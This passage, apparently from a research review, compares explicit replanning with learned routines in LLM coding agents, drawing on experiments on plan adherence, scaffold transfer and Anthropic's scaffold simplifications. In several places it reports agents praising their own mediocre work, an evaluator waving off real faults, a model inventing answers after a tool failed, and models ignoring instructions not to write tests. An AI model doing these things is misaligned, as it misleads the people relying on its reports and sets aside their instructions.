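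| 8B, reinforcement only | Model decides | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation then reinforcement | Model decides | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The untrained model did better when it planned every four steps than when it planned at every step or never planned. On a second task, finding a route through a partly hidden network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often. The best frequency varied, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the network task with little or no planning. Instructions to plan only when necessary were unreliable, because models tended to plan either always or never.

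With reinforcement learning alone, the planning agent did worse than the agent that never planned. When reinforcement learning followed imitation, it raised the planning agent's score from 0.343 to 0.387 and the non-planning agent's from 0.286 to 0.298. As with Gandhi and colleagues' Llama model, the useful behaviour had to be present before reinforcement learning could help. The small model scored only slightly higher than the best 70B result, but it generated 85 percent less text.

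Another language model judged the agent's plans. After reinforcement learning, the agent completed 20 percent of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16 percent, and replaced 41 percent for a good reason, up from 35 percent. In one game, it stopped what it was doing to find food when its health was low. The judge assessed only new plans, so the figures don't measure how often the agent kept a plan it should have dropped. The prompt also told the agent at every step to review its plan and replace it if outdated, so the scaffold still triggered each review, and the model only decided whether to replan.

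When Paglieri and colleagues penalised the agent for each token of a plan, it wrote fewer and shorter plans with little effect on its score. They suggest that a trained agent encodes some of its planning in its weights. It may instead have learned a routine that works in Crafter and rarely needs a plan. In another run, where training let the agent move further from its starting behaviour, it ended up planning only once per game, at the start.

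Written plans also let people steer the agent. With human-written plans, the fully trained agent collected a diamond after about 20 attempts. It never collected one on its own, and agents trained by imitation without reinforcement learning could not be steered this way. A person decided when a plan was outdated in these games, so the result shows that the agent could follow good plans but provides little evidence about whether it would abandon a bad one.

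### What the training tasks reward

One might conclude that a well-trained model replans whenever replanning is useful, since training rewards success and timely replanning contributes to it. But in Paglieri and colleagues' formula, "useful" means that a new plan increases the expected reward. Training can teach a model to make only those revisions that affect its score, which leads to an argument against the premise:

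1. Outcome reward makes revision more common only if attempts that revise score higher than attempts that do not.
2. In most training tasks, the goal stays fixed and the grader checks only the result.
3. Finishing an unneeded step usually leaves the result acceptable.
4. Such tasks therefore put little pressure on a model to revalue its steps, although they put plenty on it to repair errors, which do lower the score.

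Suppose 16 training attempts at the web-page task all reach a load time of 1.6 seconds with the cache half built. Eight agents then drop the cache, and eight finish it. If the grader measures only load time, all 16 attempts earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero, including the planning advantage of dropping the cache.

*EnvHarness* (2026) reports that people build most training environments by hand and that these environments are static, which partly supports the second premise. The third premise has exceptions, since a limit on steps or a penalty for generating text would favour the eight agents that stopped. But a penalty for text also penalises checking, and Paglieri and colleagues' agent responded to one by planning less.

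The closest test of the argument comes from Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took command-line tasks that an agent could solve and changed something it had relied on, for example by making a folder read-only, while keeping the goal and the grader the same. They kept a change only if the original solution now failed and another one worked. They then trained Qwen3-8B on either 8,000 ordinary tasks or an even mixture of ordinary and changed ones, and tested it on new tasks. The last column below is the changed-task score divided by the ordinary-task score.

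| Training | Ordinary tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Gap in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, mixed tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap in points but left the share of success unchanged, so it neither specifically taught adaptation nor destroyed it. Mixed training more than doubled the share, as the argument predicts. ECHO, a different training algorithm, nearly doubled the share without training on any changed tasks, which is harder to reconcile with the argument. Singh and colleagues also made the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Success on changed tasks rose from 29.5 to 32.6 percent when they added this instruction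 after training, and to 37.9 percent when they used it during training.

All these tasks penalize an agent for keeping its original strategy, so the experiment tests repair and gives only indirect evidence about revaluation. If a model needs special training to change a strategy that has stopped working, ordinary tasks seem unlikely to teach it to drop one that still works.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found evidence on both sides. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with imitation learning and another with reinforcement learning, using simple tools for map queries and arithmetic. When a tool's output included an instruction to use a different tool, the reinforcement-trained copy switched at once, while the other tended to continue with its original plan. The reinforcement-trained copy also replaced a familiar chain of tools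 with a single new one that did the same job. The new tool was available from the start, so the model had no half-finished work to abandon, and this result only resembles dropping steps that are no longer needed.

It did worse when the right action was to stop. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, it often acknowledged the failure in its reasoning and then invented an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution. In a related experiment with imitation training, they added examples of recovering from surprising tool results, and the model gave up on impossible tasks only 1.7 percent of the time. When they instead added examples of impossible tasks, it gave up 99.2 percent of the time.

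Agents also struggle when the goal changes, which fixed training tasks never require them to handle. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a request partway through, and found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, observed a similar problem in conversations. Adding a step that lists the requirements still in force before the model responds raised the model's average score from 0.367 to 0.467. Neither result shows that training is the cause, since a long history could produce the same errors.

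### Whether reasoning skill transfers

Defenders of internal planning can reply that training need not cover every situation. Abandoning a failing proof and abandoning an unneeded cache both involve comparing the current work with the goal. A model may learn to make this comparison from mathematics and apply it elsewhere, or may already have learned it from human writing about abandoned projects. On this view, reinforcement learning only has to avoid suppressing that ability.

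Some of Singh and colleagues' results with larger models support this. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the gap between ordinary and changed tasks from 44.0 to 32.6 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap fell only from 52.8 to 48.9 points, and Kimi-2.6 had its smallest gap at low effort. More reasoning therefore helps some models revise, but not all.

Models also don't always revise their strategy when they notice a change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognized the change in about 80 percent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 percent of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 percent. Some models evidently carry over much more of the skill than others, and newer models may carry over even more. But these tasks also made the old strategy fail.

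Researchers could test transfer directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, except that for one copy the goal is sometimes met early and the grader deducts points for unnecessary work afterwards. If both copies then dropped obsolete steps equally often in an unfamiliar kind of task, general reasoning skill would be enough. If only the specially trained copy dropped them, developers would have to include such tasks and penalties in training or keep a plan review step in the scaffold.

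## Learned routines: when the plan itself is stored in the model

"Internalized planning" can mean that a model has learned to work out a plan from the goal and the situation. It can also mean that the model has learned a routine, a fixed order of work stored in its weights during training, which it follows without working out a plan for the task at hand. When a developer asks for a faster web page, a model that works out its plan may add an image cache because it measured the images and found them slow, while a model with a routine may add one because caches usually followed requests for speed in its training tasks. Both write much the same code and may give the same explanation about slow images.

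Routines, such as a programmer's habit of always reproducing a bug before fixing it, are often useful because they save planning. But a routine can become an obsolete means if the model keeps following it in tasks where it no longer serves the purpose it had in training. Such a routine is harder to revalue than the half-built cache, because the agent never adopted it for a reason that applies to the current task. A reviewer who searches the context for such a reason will find either nothing or a justification the model wrote for something it was going to do anyway.

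A model that works out its plans and a model that follows a learned routine can behave identically on familiar tasks. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the instructions, the task or the scaffold and see whether the model adjusts the order of its steps accordingly.

### Measuring plan adherence

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions given to SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold in which a model searches, edits and runs code. They analysed 21,120 runs, most of them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, where hidden tests check each fix. SWE-agent's standard prompt lists four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The software does not enforce this plan.

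The researchers ran two reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, along with the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3 and a small coding model, Devstral-small. Each worked under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, and six variations on the standard plan. A program labelled every action with its phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human annotators on a sample of 320 actions. From the labels it calculated three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

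- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the run.
- Order compliance is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases found in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan leaves out.

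The overall score is their geometric mean:

plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

In one example run, the agent wrote and reran a reproduction test in steps 1 to 4, searched the code in steps 5 to 7, first tried to edit it at step 8 and began validating at step 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. The plan's order was navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, and these phases first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in those numbers has three members (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. In another example, the agent only navigated and patched, so phase compliance and order compliance are both 0.5, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is 0.63.

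Both runs failed to fix the bug, so a high score doesn't guarantee good work. We also can't tell from the score why an agent complied, because a model that follows the standard plan and a model whose routine happens to match it both get a full score. Only the altered plans can tell the two apart.

### Removing and altering the plan

The table summarizes what happened to three of the models. DeepSeek-R1 needs separate treatment.

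| Change to the standard plan | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan at all | Mostly keeps the four phases in order; solves slightly fewer bugs | Keeps most phases, often skipping reproduction; solves slightly fewer | Mostly just navigates and patches; loses more |
| Leave out reproduction | Often reproduces anyway; clear loss | Often reproduces anyway; clear loss | Complies; some loss |
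| Leave out validation | Smaller loss than without reproduction | Large loss | Slight loss |
| Add runs of the project's existing tests | Ran them already; small loss | Ran them already; small loss | Larger loss |
| Add a closing summary | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Patch before reproducing | Often reproduces first anyway; moderate loss | Moderate loss | 196 bugs solved instead of 191 |
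| Repeat the plan every five steps | Gain | Gain | Gain, and closer adherence |

Devstral-small is the clearest case of a stored routine. With no plan in its prompt, it tended to navigate, reproduce, patch and validate, in that order. When the plan put patching first, it often reproduced the bug first anyway. It may have reasoned its way to that choice, since confirming a bug before editing code is sensible, and Liu, Dehghan and colleagues interpret such departures as agents preferring a workflow that works better for them. GPT-5 mini looks more like a planner because, under the standard plan, it tended to skip reproduction on easy bugs, whose reports often include the fault's location, and to reproduce harder ones.

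Models did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. The two models that normally reproduce bugs did so less consistently with a plan that omitted only that phase, leaving three good instructions, than with no plan. The incomplete plan seems to have suppressed part of a routine that would otherwise have run in full. Explicit replanning can therefore make a capable model perform worse if the scaffold supplies a mediocre plan.

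Even the standard plan sometimes got in the way. Each model solved some bugs only when it had no plan. After the researchers excluded tasks whose outcome varied between identical runs, 16 such bugs remained for Devstral-small, seven for DeepSeek-R1, and four for each of the other two models. Under the standard plan, which led it to write a reproduction test, the model had written a faulty one and then kept changing its patch to try to pass it, even though the test no longer helped fix the bug. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues caution that a model that succeeds without any test may have seen the fix in its training data.

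DeepSeek-R1's large drop without a plan is weak evidence that reasoning models need one from outside. R1 lost the most of the four models when the plan was removed, even though it had followed the standard plan least closely. But it also failed in ways that had little to do with planning. When the researchers left reproduction out of the plan, R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 tasks, writing the call as plain text until the scaffold ended the run. When they only added a closing summary, this happened in 413 tasks. A closing summary should not affect how hard a bug is to fix, so these failures suggest that R1 was sensitive to the wording of its prompt. The researchers don't report such failures for the setting without a plan, where they describe R1's runs as short and too quick to settle on an answer. R1 was also erratic across three runs with the same standard plan, getting the same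 result each time on only 287 of 497 bugs, compared with 401 for GPT-5 mini.

All the agents were less regular on harder tasks. Average compliance fell by 13 percent on 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and more difficult set. Agents often gave up on writing a reproduction test and validated their patches with the project's existing tests instead. This is some evidence that their routines are not rigid, though the sample is small and includes only problems that at least one of the models could solve.

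### Reminders every five steps

Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the only variation that helped all four models, and the improvement held on the bugs with stable outcomes. The researchers credit the reminders with keeping agents from drifting into irrelevant subgoals, such as exploring unrelated directories. However, only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan noticeably more closely. The other models may have benefited by wandering less within a phase, which the compliance score doesn't measure.

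A reminder of this kind, which Claude Code has also used for its to-do list, repeats the plan without prompting the agent to check whether it is still right, so it is not explicit replanning. Repeating the plan works when the plan is sound and the agent has strayed from it. But if the plan is to build an image cache and the page already loads in 1.6 seconds, a reminder every five steps makes the agent more likely to finish the cache. Repeating the two-second target would be safer. The benefit of reminders therefore shows that an agent can lose track of its instructions in a long run, but not that it can tell when to abandon them.

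### Changing the task underneath a routine

Writing tests may be an outdated routine in strong coding models. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models on SWE-bench Verified, using a minimal scaffold that recommends testing but leaves the details to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4 percent of bugs and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote many tests and did slightly better than GPT-5.2, so writing many tests isn't just a sign of a weaker model.

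The researchers then told Kimi not to write any new test files, but it still wrote them for 151 of 500 bugs. Overall, it used 49 percent fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer bugs. The drop in solved bugs could easily be chance, but the results are also compatible with a loss of as much as 6.4 percentage points, so some of the tests may have been worth the extra tokens. Given the same instruction, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner still wrote test files for 73 bugs. Both are reasoning models, and *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes the same tendency in mathematics and puzzles, where such models override an unusual instruction and fall back on a familiar pattern of reasoning.

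Changing only the goal, similar to outcome devaluation, is a more direct test than an instruction against testing, which changes the permitted means. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) changed the goal at 458 points in recorded runs of a household game, a science simulation and a shopping site in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They kept the history and current situation but replaced the task with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. For instance, if the agent had been choosing a blue item, the new task might ask for a red one.

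They tested seven open models before and during fine-tuning on recorded runs. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, the old action was more common after 800 training updates than before training. In the household game, its share of responses rose from 0.6 to 14.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 6 to 55 percent for Ministral-8B. The models' attention also shifted from the words of the task toward the current observation. A smaller experiment with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern.

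Imitation training can produce this result even when the examples are sound. If placing a book on a shelf usually follows picking it up and walking to the shelf, a model can predict the action from the preceding steps without using the task description. Teaching the model to restate the task before each action didn't fix this. One model wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A training penalty that discouraged the model from giving a response the same probability under a different task did help. Qwen3-8B trained with this penalty kept fewer of the wrong actions, and its average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 percent.

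These figures are better evidence that routines exist than that they dominate. Even after fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in only about one in seven responses in the household game. The swapped-task experiment also used small models. Liu, Lin and colleagues ran only a weaker test on a frontier model, replacing the task with "xxxx" and inviting the model to ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 81.3 percent of responses in the household game. It nearly always acted when the preceding steps suggested an obvious next move, but did so in only 28.9 percent of responses when they left a choice open. Some of those actions, such as opening a cupboard, would be harmless under almost any goal. But on the shopping site, the model also acted every time when all the product options were already selected and buying was the obvious next step. The test shows that the model tends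 to take the familiar next step when it has no readable goal, but not how much a clear, contrary goal would reduce that tendency.

### Routines that form during a session

An agent can also form a routine while it works, from the record of its own actions in the context. Psychologists call the human version the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a solution that has worked before even when a better one is available. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several interchangeable groups of scheduling tools and changed which group worked without telling them. After a change, three of the four models settled into calling the same combination of groups every turn in half to two-thirds of the periods studied. GPT-5.5 did so in only 9 percent. It usually found the working group and completed the task, but kept calling failing groups as well.

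Adding an instruction to reuse whatever had last worked and switch after a failure raised GPT-5.5's score for staying with the working group from 0.14 to 0.86. MiMo-V2.5, a weaker model, barely improved, from 0.13 to 0.15. GPT-5.5 evidently could drop the useless calls but needed an explicit instruction to do so. The failing tools returned errors, so this was closer to repair than to revaluation, but the stronger model still gained more from explicit guidance than the weaker one. Unlike a routine stored in the weights, this kind of habit should also disappear in a fresh context.

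### Explicit and implicit planning in DCAS

If a model has learned the habits of one scaffold, moving it to another should expose them. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) did this with software that intercepts a scaffold's requests and sends them to a different model, without changing the scaffold. They distinguish explicit planning, in which the model writes out a plan before it acts, from implicit planning, which shapes each turn of the work. Implicit planning includes how finely to divide a task, when to stop exploring and start editing, and what to do after a failure. It is broader than a learned routine because it can also involve fresh judgement.

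Their first experiment varied only the source of the written plan. The executor, Qwen3-Coder-30B working in Claude Code, solved 42.8 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with no plan and 48.2 percent with a plan it wrote itself. It solved 49.2 percent with a plan from the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, between 54.2 and 56 percent with one from Claude Opus 4.5, and 57.8 percent with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

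Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans solely to plan quality. But the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing the plan, while the run without a plan had only 100 turns of execution. A plan written after that much exploration can include a diagnosis of which file is at fault and why. The executor may therefore have benefited as much from a stronger model's understanding of the bug as from a better order of work. Even the 5.4-point gain from a self-written plan may come partly from the extra exploration. Because the planner wrote the plan once, before execution began, the experiment doesn't measure what a review halfway through would add.

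The researchers then tried training the executor to do the planning itself. They had another open model, GLM-4.7, use Claude Code to plan and fix bugs, and kept 576 runs that ended in a correct fix. From these they built two training sets, one with only the planning turns and one with both planning and execution. The table gives the percentage of bugs solved after training on each.

| Scaffold | Training | No plan | Self-written plan |
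|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None | 42.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Code | Planning only | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Claude Code | Planning and execution | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | None | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| OpenCode | Planning and execution | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | None | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| mini-swe-agent | Planning and execution | 39.2 | 42.4 |

Training on planning turns alone raised the score by 11 points without a written plan, and asking the model to write one added nothing. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that this training taught the model to plan implicitly but not to use an explicit plan. Training on the set that included execution raised the score by 10 points without a written plan, and a self-written plan added another 3. They infer that this training taught both skills, because the model had seen examples of plans being carried out.

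The gain of 10 or 11 points is substantial. The difference between the two kinds of planning is less certain, because it is only 3 points, or 15 bugs, with a single attempt at each bug. The standard error for a score near 50 percent on 500 bugs is about 2.2 points. The name "planning only" may also be misleading. That set contains 14,162 samples from 576 runs, or about 25 turns per bug, so much of it presumably shows a model searching through code. The executor may have learned to explore better, or may have benefited from successful examples of the same kind of work. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed a third model trained on execution turns alone, or on runs with deliberately bad plans, and they acknowledge that these controls are missing.

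### Stored routine or transferable skill

The fine-tuned model also improved in two scaffolds it had never seen in training. Thangarajah and colleagues take this as proof of a structural skill, because they argue that a model that had only memorized Claude Code's conventions would have got worse in other scaffolds. But a memorized routine could also explain the improvement. "Search, plan, edit, test" is a useful order of work in any coding scaffold, so a model that had memorized it would improve in all of them.

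The size of the gains is more informative. Without a written plan, training added 10 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, so most of the benefit did not transfer outside Claude Code. The gain was smaller in OpenCode, which has a separate planning phase like Claude Code's, than in mini-swe-agent, which has none. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the model had learned planning conventions, though OpenCode's higher starting score may have left less room for improvement.

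Other developers report similar losses. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) notes that training on one scaffold's runs steadily improves performance in that scaffold but transfers only weakly to others. Models trained in OpenHands, a popular open-source scaffold, did poorly in SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands.

A fine-tuned model can do poorly in a new scaffold even if its plan transfers, because scaffolds also differ in how a model must write its tool calls and in how much text they accept. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four publicly available fine-tuned models in four scaffolds and emphasized how far the models' scores fell outside the scaffold each was trained in. The results look different after subtracting each model's score before fine-tuning. The figures below show these gains in percentage points.

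| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego (trained in OpenHands) | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| Nebius (trained in OpenHands) | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |
| SERA (other training) | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Nex-N1 (several formats) | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |

Training helped in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception occurred because OpenCode couldn't read the format of SWE-Lego's tool calls. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent than in the scaffold it was trained in, but before training it had scored only 8 percent there, and part of the gain may have come from learning to issue usable commands. Nebius kept only about a quarter of its gain in mini-swe-agent. SWE-Lego therefore learned more than a routine tied to OpenHands, but Nebius's results show that training doesn't always produce a fully general skill.

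Training in several scaffolds at once might favour general skill over routine. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3-8B in four scaffolds. Reinforcement learning added less than one percentage point on average in those scaffolds and no reliable gain in a fifth, unfamiliar one. Because the improvement was so small, the experiment provides almost no evidence about transfer. However, changing the scaffold altered the model's mix of searching, editing and testing far more than the additional training did, so the surrounding software still strongly affects the order of work, at least for a small model.

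Together, the experiments suggest that training gives models both skills that help in unfamiliar scaffolds and a habitual order of work that they sometimes follow even when the instructions or the task call for another. The evidence for this habit is strongest in small models that learned by imitation. None of the experiments measures the case at issue here, in which a model has begun a sensible step and then learns that the goal no longer requires that step.

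DCAS can't answer this question for frontier reasoning models. Its executor had 30 billion parameters, and the researchers disabled reasoning during both training and testing. It had to act on each turn without thinking first, so a written plan gave it something that a reasoning model can produce for itself. A frontier model might therefore gain much less than 15 points from a supplied plan. It might also have stronger routines, because developers increasingly train such models inside a coding-agent loop. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that models have learned from this training the kind of planning that scaffolds used to impose. If so, a model whose scaffold no longer has a planning step may follow the plan that worked best during training rather than plan freely.

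## What developers have removed from scaffolds and what they have kept

Developers who remove planning steps from scaffolds reason that each part of a scaffold makes up for something the model can't do, and that newer models often can. Lance Martin makes this argument in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). A planner-executor-replanner scaffold, for example, is designed on the assumption that a model won't revisit its plan unprompted. If a newer model does, each forced review uses an extra call and adds little. Martin also warns that an outdated part can hold back a capable model, and advises developers to keep asking what they can stop doing.

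The argument depends on how a developer finds out that an assumption no longer holds. The usual test is to remove the part of the scaffold built on it and see whether results get worse. On tasks where every subgoal stays useful to the end, a scaffold without a replanner will do just as well and cost less to run. Removing the replanner would hurt results only on tasks like the image cache, where a step becomes unnecessary halfway through, and Martin reports no tests of that kind.

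His clearest figures concern memory. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, agents summarized their own history when it grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent no matter how large its budget for this was. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 84 percent. These results complicate the argument, because they show that part of a scaffold can become more valuable as models improve and make better use of it.

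### Three versions of a coding scaffold

In March 2026, Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, described how a scaffold for building whole applications changed over three Claude models. This is the most detailed account of removing a scaffold's parts one by one.

| Model | Context resets | Division of the work | Planning | Separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | One feature at a time | An agent splits the user's specification into tasks | No |
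| Opus 4.5 | No | Sprints of one feature each | An agent writes the specification | After every sprint |
| Opus 4.6 | No | Left to the model | An agent writes the specification | At the end |

Context resets addressed Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window. Summarizing the history didn't fix this, so the scaffold cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a written handover of the current state and the next steps. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets, which Martin calls "dead weight" in a scaffold for that model.

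Resets may have had a second benefit that neither engineer discusses. A fresh agent doesn't have hours of its own work on a cache in its context, so it might be more likely to question whether the page still needs one, if the handover includes the two-second target. A developer who checks only whether the model still stops too early won't find out whether it now keeps working longer than it needs to.

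For Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran built a system of three agents. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification but left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in them would spread through all the later work. A generator built one feature per sprint. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and an evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a "contract". After the sprint, the evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and failed the sprint if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

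The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games into 16 features in ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone contained 27 criteria. The finished program could run a playable game. A single agent given the same request produced a program whose game characters didn't respond to the controls. But the three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much, and Rajasekaran doesn't say how a single agent would have done with a similar budget. With only one run of each setup, we can't tell how much the planner, the sprints and the evaluator each contributed.

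Rajasekaran first tried to simplify this system with a radical cut, but performance fell and it was unclear which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then started again, removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and with that model Rajasekaran could remove the sprints. The planner was still needed because without it the generator started building before it had specified anything and produced an application with fewer features.

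The simplified system built a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours without sprints. This is good evidence that the new model could do a long job without the scaffold dividing the work, but weaker evidence that sprints had become useless. The model and the test application had both changed since the earlier run, and Rajasekaran doesn't report giving Opus 4.6 the same request with and without sprints.

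None of the three versions contained a replanner like the one LangChain published. The closest equivalent was the review before each sprint, which was meant to ensure that the generator was building the right thing. For the image cache, that review would have been a natural time to compare the latest load time with the target. Removing the sprints removed that opportunity, and an evaluator that runs only at the end is too late to spare the agent unnecessary work.

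### What the separate evaluator checks

Rajasekaran kept the evaluator because agents that judged their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too lenient in early runs. It found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its standards were acceptable, but found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. An evaluator that runs on the same model as the generator may still miss many of the same problems.

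With Opus 4.5, the evaluator found significant faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the generator could already do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

Both faults are cases of missing work. The evaluator compares the application with the specification, so it mainly protects against stopping too early. That could make it harder for the generator to drop a feature that is no longer needed. If the specification lists an image cache and the generator abandons it because the application already meets its two-second target at 1.6 seconds, the evaluator may report the cache as incomplete and send the generator back to finish it. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the evaluator the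 two-second target along with the feature list, and let it remove features from the list.

In an earlier web design experiment, Rajasekaran did require the agent to reconsider its approach. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds, and after each evaluation the generator had to choose between refining its design and starting an entirely different one. In one run, it had a polished but predictable page for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through, which Rajasekaran thought an unusual creative leap. Repeated reconsideration had a drawback in other runs, where Rajasekaran regularly preferred a design from the middle of the run to the final one. Rajasekaran instructed the generator to change direction if its approach wasn't working, but not to check whether the work was still needed.

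### The to-do list in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally had a tool called TodoWrite, which the model used to list its steps at the start and tick them off as it worked. Thariq Shihipar, who works on the product, writes in *Seeing like an agent* (2026) that early models often forgot what they were supposed to do even with the list, so the developers inserted a reminder every five turns.

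Shihipar writes that with later models, the reminders made Claude think it had to stick to the list instead of changing it when it realized it needed a different course. This is the most direct report from a developer that a planning aid kept an agent on an outdated plan, but Shihipar doesn't say how often it happened or whether a differently worded reminder would have avoided it.

Anthropic replaced TodoWrite with tools for creating and updating tasks. The model could change or delete a task, record which tasks depended on others, and share updates with subagents, which are other copies of the model working on parts of the job. Shihipar describes the new tools as a way for agents to communicate, whereas the old list was meant to keep one model on track.

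On 14 August 2026, four months after Shihipar's account, Anthropic turned off both the old tools and their replacements by default for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Anthropic recommends turning the tools back on only if an application uses them to log the work or show the user its progress. Older models, up to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still get them by default.

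Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update*, measured only one task with and without the list. Without it, the task took 5 turns instead of 7, output fell from 2,286 to 1,373 tokens, and the cost fell by a fifth, from $0.405 to $0.323. Ishikawa works for a company that resells Anthropic's services and didn't report whether the quality of the result changed. The figures show that keeping a list uses resources, but they can't show whether the model drops unneeded steps equally well without one.

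The reminders repeated the list without prompting the model to review it. Shihipar's experience is therefore evidence against repeating an old plan, but it provides little evidence about having the model check, at the same interval, whether the plan still makes sense.

### Why reminders helped one agent and hindered another

Shihipar's account seems to conflict with the experiment by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, in which repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models, but the plans were of different kinds. The experiment used a general four-phase plan for fixing bugs, and learning more about a particular bug is unlikely to make "validate the patch" bad advice. A list that Claude writes for itself is more specific and depends on what Claude knew when it wrote the list, so new information can make an item wrong.

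The models differed too. A weaker model strays from its instructions more often, so it benefits more from having them repeated. A stronger model may not need a reminder of the plan, and may follow one too literally. In an interview published by Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Shihipar and his colleague Cat Wu describe a similar effect of ordinary instructions. They had cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, by 80 percent for their newest models and kept the full version for older ones. Wu's example was a rule to verify every change to a web page. The rule was right about nine times in ten, but the model also applied it when a user wanted a quick change to a few words.

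If stale lists are the problem, reminders of a sound plan should help a strong model or at least do it no harm. If strong models overreact to reminders, even reminders of a sound plan should sometimes make them rigid, so that they reproduce a bug whose cause is already obvious, for instance. A developer could test these two explanations by giving a weak and a strong model the same tasks, with a reminder of either a sound list or one that contains an obsolete step. Shihipar's observation is informal, and the experiment by Liu, Dehghan and colleagues included no plan that went out of date during the run, so neither provides this comparison.

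OpenAI gives similar advice about prompts. According to its guidance for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal coding tests and cut costs by 33 to 67 percent. OpenAI removed repeated instructions and examples and simplified tool descriptions. The quoted guidance doesn't mention planning steps, so it supports cutting clutter in general more than it supports removing replanning.

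### Mini-SWE-agent and the minimal scaffold

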